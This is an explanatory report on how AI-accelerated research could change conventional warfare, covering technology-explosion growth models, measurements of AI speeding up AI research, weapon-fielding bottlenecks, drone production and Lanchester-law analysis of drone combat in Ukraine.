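# How AI-Accelerated Progress Could Affect Non-Nuclear Warfare

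## What is meant by AI-accelerated military progress?

AI-accelerated military progress is the faster invention, design and production of weapons and other military technology as AI systems take over part of the research. Most public discussion of military AI is about software used in weapons and headquarters, which might recognise a vehicle in a drone's camera image, steer a missile in its last seconds of flight, or sort intelligence reports for a commander. Such software affects how well a force fights with the technology it has, whereas AI that does research would lead to new technology, and could do so in many fields at once, from batteries to codebreaking.

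*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, makes the same distinction. It accepts that specialised AI is already changing warfare, but argues that general models, which can plan, reason and speed up science, may matter more. It cites the marine chronometer as a precedent. This clock for commercial navigation let ships fix their longitude, and European navies could soon threaten countries that had been safe from them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that scholars of international relations have nonetheless concentrated on specialised AI. It contrasts this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, including research.

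Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and depend on staying hidden. In this example, before the last of them first deploys, submarine detection would already be fifty years beyond where it would otherwise have been when that submarine retired.

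### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the fullest argument that AI could speed up progress across all areas of technology in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They call a period in which research by AI compresses decades of technological progress into years a "technology explosion". They compare two growth rates and then estimate how much growth a tenfold speed-up would need.

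Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. To put AI on the same scale, MacAskill and Moorhouse count the remote human researchers it would take to match what all AI systems contribute. That number rises because the stock of chips available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing needed to run a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. (They cite, for example, a 500-fold fall in under three years in the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which was released in late 2022.) Multiplied together, the two trends give 25-fold growth a year, an increase of 2,400%, which is about 600 times the human rate.

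While AI does only a small share of research, growth in AI effort barely increases total research effort. Once AI effort equals human effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades, the total starts to grow almost as fast as AI effort does.

More effort does not bring progress in proportion. Easy discoveries come first, so later ones cost more work, and researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another. A standard model from growth economics captures both effects:

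$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$, set at 0.75, accounts for duplicated research, and $\beta$, set at 2.4, accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find. In the long run technology grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of effort, so if the number of researchers grows 4% a year, technology grows 1.25% a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast for a decade, effort must first jump about 21.5-fold and then grow 40% a year. Together these increases multiply effort by roughly 620, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse say research effort must grow at least 600-fold in ten years, or double about once a year.

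Their conservative scenario easily meets this requirement. It assumes that AI reaches parity with human researchers just as power shortages stop training runs from growing, and that AI does not set off ever faster improvement in its own software. AI effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade, and in their model that produces more than three hundred years of progress at today's pace. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, but the projected growth is still a thousand times greater.

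The speed-up would be uneven across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect less in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Military technology spans this whole range, from new codebreaking methods, which are mostly mathematics, to new jet engines, which have to be run on a test stand.

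### The last century at ten times the speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. That century produced radar, jet aircraft, reconnaissance satellites, drones and the atomic bomb. In this compressed version, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, the 1962 US-Soviet confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba, begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

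Accelerated progress matters because it would be uneven. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner, but people would still think, argue and learn at their old pace, and elections and treaty talks would keep roughly their old schedules. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version of their thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers might help a good deal, though leaders would still have to absorb the advice.

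### Doubts about the argument

The 600-to-1 ratio is probably the weakest number in the argument. It counts every improvement in chips and software as growth in AI effort but measures human effort only by the number of researchers, although they get better computers every year too. The trends behind the AI figure also depend on one another. For example, if algorithms stopped improving, investors would probably buy fewer chips. The conclusion can still hold without the ratio. If AI effort grew only 2.5-fold a year after parity, instead of 25-fold, it would grow about 9,500-fold in a decade, close to the stricter requirement.

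Whether AI reaches parity with human researchers at all matters much more. If AI did a fifth of a researcher's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the researcher would be only 25% faster. AI could therefore outperform people at most parts of research and leave the overall pace nearly unchanged until it could do the rest as well. Test scores are a poor guide to parity because most tests pose self-contained problems with quick feedback. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that scientists also have to choose what to study, coordinate with other teams and wait days for results.

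The case for a large speed-up covers only the thinking part of research, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) acknowledges. Artificial researchers would still need to run experiments and collect data, and how far extra computing helps with that varies by field. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant thought would make each experiment far more informative, and that simulations and old data could replace some experiments. They add that slow fields cannot hold back overall progress because it is an average. This argument works for a "century of progress" in general but is less helpful for war, because the average can rise through advances in mathematics and theoretical economics while torpedoes improve at their usual pace. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues also point out that even a brilliant design has to get through procurement and production.

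Some critics doubt that AI helps science much, even with the thinking in research. Pruet and colleagues quote the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow a field down by making good predictions from a wrong theory, so that researchers keep the theory longer. They also quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of acceleration and no sound way to project it.

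### AI-assisted research in late 2026

The best measurements are of AI research itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

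The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Faster progress does not by itself prove that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

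If the factor of two is right, though, individual researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing used to train it and the quality of the methods. Since computing did not drive the speed-up, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, and allowing for that raises her estimate to about ten times. She calls the figure very uncertain, and it would be much lower if the true acceleration were nearer 1.4. Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa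 (2026) infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) measures this with r, the returns to research effort. Once AI has taken over all AI research, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Historical estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers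 deliberately slow down. METR's report was their main reason for bringing the date forward.

This is strong evidence that AI can speed up at least some research. But AI research is close to the ideal case for a speedup, because an AI agent can change a program, run it and see the result on the same computers. A twofold gain there makes parity more likely to come soon, though it is weak evidence of how much faster anyone could develop a quieter submarine.

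### Terms for conflict short of nuclear war

Conventional war is armed conflict fought without nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The term covers new methods as well as old ones, so a war between fleets of autonomous drones would be conventional. A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage an opponent's systems. States carry out cyber operations in peacetime as well as in war.

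Many cyber operations, like sabotage, cutting undersea cables and harassing ships, are hostile acts that fall below the threshold of war. That threshold is unclear. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence against an "armed attack" but does not define the term. Governments often choose acts that do harm but leave the victim unsure whether force would be a justified response.

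The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. If a drone costs $1,000 and shooting it down costs $10,000, the balance in that exchange favours the attacker, and a defender with the same budget will run out of money first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that drone swarms may shift the balance this way, because building a swarm currently costs much less than protecting against one. However, a weapon that favours the attacker in a single exchange can help the defender in the war as a whole, because an invaded country can use the same cheap drones to destroy the invader's tanks.

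Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. If one state could destroy all of another's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, that threat would be empty, and both sides would have a reason to fire first in a crisis. A secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, removes that reason. Pruet and colleagues explain that three NATO countries and Russia rely on hard-to-find missile submarines for this ability. Non-nuclear inventions can therefore undermine nuclear deterrence by exposing the submarines or shooting down the missiles they launch, although analysts disagree about whether even very advanced AI could make either possible.

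### Three separate effects

Faster military progress could change how wars are fought, how often they start and how many people they kill. Any of these can change without the others. An army might replace most of its crewed vehicles with drones and still lose as many soldiers as before. A government that expects a rival to pull ahead in technology might attack early, and both sides would then fight with the weapons they already own. Some of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that AI would make it politically easier to go to war, since a leader who risks few soldiers has less to explain at home. That could mean more wars and fewer deaths in each. If wars became twice as common and each killed a third as many people, total deaths would fall by a third.

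## How quickly could faster research become fielded weapons?

A new weapon changes a war only once soldiers have enough of it and know how to use it. Before that, engineers have to design and test it, a government has to decide to buy it, factories have to make it, and units have to train with it and work out new tactics. AI that does research would shorten the design work most, so how much sooner the weapon reaches the field would depend mainly on the other steps.

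### From design to tactics

Much of weapon design is calculation, simulation and writing software, which AI can speed up a great deal. Testing is harder to speed up. AI can analyse the results of a trial in minutes, but a drone still has to fly in rain, smoke and radio jamming before anyone knows whether it works in those conditions.

Buying weapons depends on agreement among people. AI could draft contracts and compare bids, but legislators still have to approve the money, and the army, navy and air force have to agree on how to divide it. Production needs buildings, machines, workers and materials. AI can improve a factory's layout long before it can replace a missing battery supplier. Simulators could help recruits learn faster, and drones that steer themselves would take less skill to operate. But commanders develop tactics partly by trying them against an opponent who is also adapting.

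Software can skip several of these steps. If an army already owns the drones, better guidance software needs no new factory and perhaps little new training. Faster research would therefore probably improve software in the field well before it improved ships and aircraft.

Consider a ten-year programme with four years of design, two of testing, and four of production and training:

| | Design | Testing | Production and training | Total |
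|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| Design ten times faster | 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Other steps also twice as fast | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Every step ten times faster | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Making design ten times faster makes the whole programme only about 1.6 times faster. Speeding up design further saves at most another five months, whereas halving the time spent on the other steps saves three years. The example is simplified, because real steps overlap and a failed test sends engineers back to revise the design. Faster design would shorten each round of revision and testing.

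Delay also does more harm when research is fast, because a weapon can be decades out of date by the time it is fielded, as in Pruet and colleagues' submarine example. A country might do better to buy cheap weapons in small batches and replace them often than to order an expensive fleet meant to last decades.

### Eight bottlenecks in the US military

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight bottlenecks and considers which obstacles would give way in a total war against an equal opponent such as China. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed officials, drone makers and Ukrainian soldiers for the study, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in August 2026.

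| Bottleneck | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the computers and sensors that reliable autonomy needs | Money and talent would help, though perhaps not with the hardest problems |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as accessories to helicopters | Resistance would fade after early setbacks |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one drone, the Switchblade | Reviews would speed up |
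| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone | These would be among the first to disappear |
| Industrial challenges | US drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Output would rise, but some parts would stay scarce |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout helicopter drone needed six years of development and trials after its first flight | Tests would get shorter, but commanders would still want minimum standards |
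| Integration | Units received new drones without guidance on how to fight with them | This would stay difficult |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some approvals would speed up, but people would keep the final say |

The Fire Scout's history resembles the worked example. Northrop Grumman won the contract in 2012 and flew the aircraft a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to get rid of it in 2024. The THAAD missile defence system took longer. Its contract was awarded in 1992 and tests began in 1995, but the Army did not field it until 2008. Lockheed, the manufacturer, blamed years of failed tests on rushed development and poor quality control, so hurrying the early work evidently delayed the system.

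Better designs would not have helped the Replicator Initiative much. The Pentagon launched this programme in 2023 to deliver several thousand expendable drones within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause of the shortfall. The programme had no budget of its own, so the armed services insisted on their existing contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft.

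War would remove some of this delay. In the Second World War, the US government set up a board with sweeping powers over industry within weeks of Pearl Harbor. But haste can make weapons less reliable. The Army Air Forces rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete and lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Even proven weapons take time to put into use. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and the first arrived in August 2024. Ukrainian pilots needed several more months before they could fly them consistently.

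Steckler picked his cases to show how programmes stall, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical one takes. He also describes an American programme that moved quickly, a long-range attack drone called LUCAS. SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for it in summer 2025, and the US military was using it in combat less than a year later. The company had copied an Iranian drone already proven in war, which must have saved a good deal of design and testing.

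### Adaptation in Ukraine

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed system. It now takes as little as two weeks, according to Steckler. At its fastest, the process is 26 to 52 times quicker than before, compared with the tenfold speed-up in the worked example. Ukraine achieved this by changing its rules and accepting more failures, without needing AI researchers.

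Early in the war in Ukraine, Ukrainian volunteers could field useful military AI software in weeks, while many parts of the US Department of Defense (DOD) struggled to do so with far more time and money. To explain why, Gregory Allen interviewed dozens of people for *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs*, published in 2023 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. He told DefenseScoop (2023) that the volunteers' speed was the first thing that surprised him.

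The two-week figure covers only testing and approval. Soldiers say a pilot needs about three months of training to be even minimally effective with an FPV ("first-person-view") drone, a small aircraft that the pilot steers using video from its camera. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. A new drone that handles like the old one could therefore reach the front within weeks, but one that requires new skills would take months.

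Ukraine can approve drones this quickly because they are cheap and plentiful. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." A military can't do that with a missile submarine. Ukrainian units also learn within days whether a change works because they are using it against a real enemy. An army at peace doesn't get that feedback, however fast its research is.

Even in Ukraine, people and equipment slow the fielding of new weapons. Senior leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt, because both looked too crude, and Russia gained an early advantage. Engineers need hours to fit fast-changing AI software to drones that different workshops have built by hand, 3D-printed or mass-produced. Larger drones need catapults, which are in short supply and break after about twenty launches.

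### Who can build the most drones?

Ukraine makes millions of drones a year, but officials give very different totals. In July 2026 President Zelensky put output at 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Six weeks earlier, a senior defence official had said that four million a year was not close to enough, and that Ukraine could make 20 million if its allies helped (Korshak, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*, 2026). The higher figure may describe capacity and the lower one actual output. By Steckler's figures, Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, or 3.3 million a year, which fits the lower total better. Only a small share are long-range drones, of which Ukraine makes about 300 a day and plans to reach 1,000 (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day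 Against Russia*, 2026).

Steckler writes that Russia also makes millions of drones a year, but he doesn't give an exact total. He puts China's share of the world drone market at more than 80%. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world produced about 16 million drones in 2025. If China made 80% of those, it made about 13 million and all other countries together made about three million, which is less than even the lower figure for Ukraine alone. The estimates probably count different kinds of drone. China's market share also includes civilian sales, so it is a better guide to what Chinese factories could make in a war than to what the Chinese military has now.

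The United States is far behind on cheap drones. It makes more than Replicator's few hundred, but the Army's new SkyFoundry programme aims to make and buy millions within two to three years, which shows how much production must grow. One manufacturer put the cost of building drones in the United States at 100 times the cost elsewhere, because American rules restrict Chinese parts in weapons. Labour is expensive too. A Kyiv drone maker told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, while comparable American workers earn more than $5,000. AI also adds to shortages, because companies building data centres buy the same Caterpillar engines for their generators that one American maker of uncrewed boats needs.

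Ukraine and Russia both still depend on China for cheap drone parts, which Ukraine has spent years trying to replace without fully succeeding. In a long war, control over the supply of motors, batteries and basic chips could matter more than how many drones each side had at the start.

Production can grow quickly once governments want it to. Denain and Rivière studied past surges in demand and found that American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with enormous government funding. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best and usually two years or more in the West, though American firms can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Drone production is easier to expand because workshops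 can start making drones without a purpose-built factory. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, with human workers still running the factories.

### The limits of good advice

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that a sufficiently intelligent AI adviser could remove the organisational delays. He imagines an AI that works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. People would still have to set up factories and make "a thousand tiny policy decisions", and the military would then face thousands more choices about how to use the swarms. The people involved want different things, and each knows something the others don't.

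Fearon supports this with two results from the theory of collective choice. Arrow's theorem proves that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem proves, roughly, that no general voting rule can guarantee that people never gain by misreporting what they want. An AI cannot find a procedure that these theorems rule out, however intelligent it is.

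The theorems offer less support than they seem to. They show that no procedure works perfectly in all cases, but they do not imply that decisions must be slow. One of Arrow's conditions is that no single person dictates the result, and armies routinely give a commander that power. The point about private information is more convincing, and Steckler saw an example of it as an officer. In 2014 the Army began pairing its Shadow drones with Apache helicopters. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could handle, so some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. But the Army rewarded persistence and good news, and junior officers had few ways to complain. The Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing, and kept the programme until 2025.

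An AI adviser that relied on the Army's official reports would have been just as wrong. It might have noticed from the flight logs that crews avoided the drones, but someone would have had to give it the logs and act on its answer. Fearon concludes that the greatest military benefit from AI may go to whichever country uses it to make its defence industry far more efficient. He thinks this depends more on a country's government and society than on its AI. Ukraine's two-week approvals fit that view because they show how much an organisation can change when its survival is at stake.

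### Robots that build robots

Automation could make some of these organisational problems irrelevant. If robots could build factories and more robots, production would no longer depend on finding, paying and training workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast such an economy could grow. He assumes that AGI has arrived and argues that it could operate machines as well.

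Building many more factories today would achieve little, because there would be nobody to work in them. The United States therefore consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could manufacture AI and robots to do the work could put nearly all its output into growth. Binder calculates the maximum growth rate from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Physical output would double about every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. The calculation requires no new inventions beyond the AI and robots.

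Some tasks might be hard to automate, but Binder thinks they would not hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. This argument works for tasks like welding, but less well for Fearon's policy decisions, because adding ministers would not speed up a weapon's approval proportionally. Binder argues that competition would limit political delay, because automated factories could be built almost anywhere and a country that refused them would fall behind one that accepted them.

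Production would grow slowly at first in any case. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation about four. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a gradual start, since people would have to help build the first capable robots, although AI could design the robots and manage the workers. The starting number of humanoid robots is also small. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 in 2025, and that the supply of precision gears would cap production at about 500,000 a year. They expect that cap to rise, and think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges. Their estimates may be too low for later years because they mostly leave out robots building robots.

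Because growth starts slowly, a head start gives less of an advantage in war. Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. But as long as electricity generation takes four years to double, the same lead means only about 40% more electricity.

Automated factories would also shorten only one step, production. Suppose production takes three of the last four years in the ten-year programme and training takes one. With instant production and tenfold faster design, the weapon would still take 3.4 years, including two for testing. Robots could shorten testing by building more prototypes and running many trials at once, which would help most with drones cheap enough to lose in tests.

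## How would the conventional battlefield change?

Drones cheap enough to lose in tests are also cheap enough to lose in battle, which could help an army that buys thousands of simple machines against one that buys a few hundred excellent ones. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), published by RAND, an American research institute, covers this contest between quantity and quality, as well as hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. For the conventional battlefield, it recommends that the US military use AI to field forces in larger numbers, deceive the enemy and support "mission command", in which senior officers set goals and local commanders decide how to reach them.

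Their report is about AI so capable that thinking is no longer scarce. The AI used in the war in Ukraine is much simpler, so evidence from that war can test only parts of the argument.

### Quantity against quality

The United States has long preferred a small number of very good weapons. To see when that choice fails, Burdette and colleagues use the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition that dates from the First World War. Two forces shoot at each other until one is gone. If $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of aircraft on each side, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which one aircraft on each side destroys enemies, then

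$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting and how good they are. If the two sides have numbers $A$ and $B$ and quality $a$ and $b$, then $aA^2 - bB^2$ stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger fighting strength (quality times the square of numbers) wins. Numbers are squared because a force twice as large fires twice as many shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets.

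ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's main example. One side has 300 advanced fighters, each nine times as lethal as an enemy aircraft, and the other has 950 cheaper ones. A fleet's strength is its relative lethality per aircraft times the square of its size, so the advanced fleet has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the cheaper fleet has 950² = 902,500. The cheaper fleet wins but loses about 650 aircraft.

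The 9-to-1 edge is roughly the advantage that Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had over the American propeller-driven P-51D Mustang in 1945. Burdette and colleagues think this is about as large an edge as anyone can get over a capable opponent. If they are right, having slightly more than three times as many forces will always be enough to overcome an opponent's edge in this model.

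In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total. Burdette and colleagues think AI could change this, because a robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or trained pilot, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. They estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about the same as 202 J-20s.

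The saving from robotic fighters depends heavily on which crewed fighter they are compared with. The US Air Force is developing its own robotic fighters, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. CSIS's *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat* estimates that they will cost $25–30 million each, about a tenth of what officials first expected the next crewed fighter to cost. An F-35, which the United States already flies, costs about $80 million. The table applies the square law to two air forces with equal budgets.

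| Comparison | Robotic aircraft for the price of one crewed aircraft | Edge in quality the crewed aircraft needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Valkyrie-type fighter and J-20 | 4.7 | 22 to 1 |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft and F-35 | About 3 | About 9 to 1 |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft and planned crewed fighter | About 10 | About 100 to 1 |

Against the F-35, the robotic fleet at best breaks even if the edge in quality really is nine to one. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*, a study of how fighter costs grow, also cautions that unit prices like these exclude development, testing and upkeep, and cites an official estimate of $1.58 trillion for sustaining the F-35 over its lifetime. Robots in storage should need much less upkeep, though their software will need constant updating. The robots also need missiles, which cost the same whichever aircraft fires them.

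### What the square law leaves out

The square law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at every enemy from the start. If the 950 cheap aircraft arrived in two waves of 475, perhaps because their bases are far apart, the 300 advanced fighters would win instead of losing. They would have about 255 aircraft left after destroying the first wave and about 200 after destroying the second.

If the battle breaks up into separate duels, numbers lose their double benefit. Strength is then quality times numbers, or 2,700 for the advanced fleet and 950 for the cheap one. The cheap fleet would need almost three times its current number of aircraft to match the advanced one. Long-range missiles could have a similar effect by letting the better aircraft fire and leave before most of the cheap ones came within range.

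The model also leaves out geography, fuel, surprise and retreat. Cheap aircraft that can't cross the western Pacific add nothing to a battle over Taiwan, however many a country has. More broadly, the Stimson Center's *The Future of American Airpower* (2026) argues that American plans that mix traditional methods with promised technology rest partly on historical myths, and that the resulting force would fall short even if the new aircraft performed as promised.

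Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*. They think large quantities of expendable drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with bigger forces. But the other power can buy expendable drones too. If both sides do, the advantage goes to whichever can build more, which at present is probably China.

### Cheap drones in Ukraine

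Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026. Drones caused 32,739 of these casualties, or about 71%. These figures come from one side of the war. The Ukrainian Defence Ministry says it has video of every drone casualty and that its innovation agency verifies them, but units have a reason to claim as many as possible because verified hits earn them points that they can exchange for equipment.

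Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says drones account for over 95% of strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This is a share of strikes, not casualties. A drone strike may hit an empty vehicle, while one artillery shell can wound several people, so both figures could be right.

Cheap drones have also driven much more expensive weapons from the front. A Ukrainian military spokesman told reporters in September that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults, because drones threatened anything within 20 kilometres of the front. If Ukraine used 9,000 drones a day, as Steckler estimates, it used about eight for every Russian casualty that drones caused in September. Many of those drones were used for scouting or against vehicles, so the true number per casualty is lower. Even eight FPV drones, at under $1,000 each, cost far less than one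 guided anti-tank missile.

This is good evidence that cheap weapons can beat expensive ones, but it doesn't confirm the square law. The aircraft in the model survive to shoot again, and they draw fire away from one another. An FPV drone usually flies once and explodes, which makes it more like a guided shell. Doubling the number of drones therefore doubles the hits, and does better than that only when the salvo overwhelms a defence that can handle a limited number at once.

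Defences have improved as well. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet-powered attack drones by late September. President Zelensky said that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on such drones and similar weapons in 2027. At a 55% interception rate, Russia has to launch about 2.2 drones for each one that gets through, and at 90% it would have to launch ten.

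Whether a defender can keep shooting down drones depends on what each interception costs. A Patriot missile costs several million dollars, roughly a hundred times as much as one of Iran's propeller-driven Shahed drones. A country that fired a Patriot at every Shahed would soon run out of missiles. Interceptor drones such as Ukraine's Sting are cheaper. But a Patriot may still be worth firing at a Shahed to save a power station.

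Ukraine's own cheap drones have had setbacks. In June 2026, Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reported that the FP-1, one of Ukraine's main weapons for striking deep inside Russia, might be recovering some of its effectiveness after a long, steep decline. A stockpile of a hundred thousand drones is much less useful if the enemy learns to stop that model.

### Automatic guidance and jamming

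Most first-person-view (FPV) drone attacks fail when a pilot has to steer all the way to the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from early 2025, puts the success rate at 10–20% for these attacks and 70–80% for attacks with automatic guidance. Units with automatic guidance could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

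With automatic guidance, the pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks the target on the video, typically from about a kilometre away. A program on the drone then tracks the target from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Soldiers can learn to use these functions in half an hour to a day, instead of the usual three months.

The success rates come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone companies, which have a product to sell. A hit within a "reasonable radius" also counts as a success. Few drones had the technology at the time. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces the emergence of AI drones in Ukraine") (Valle, 2026) reports that pilots were still flying drones by hand in June 2026,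 with neural networks steering the last stretch.

None of this requires the most advanced AI. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) notes that Ukraine's models are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models and run on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than the H200, a data-centre chip. A more capable AI could still write better versions of this software.

Russia has used better hardware to resist jamming. Its glide bombs steer by satellite navigation, which Ukraine tries to jam. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) describes how journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua estimated the bombs' accuracy from craters in satellite images. In June 2025, 285 of the 704 craters in one area lay outside open fields, 1.3 times the roughly 218 expected if the bombs had fallen at random. In another area, the ratio was between nearly 2 and 3.5 from May to July 2026.

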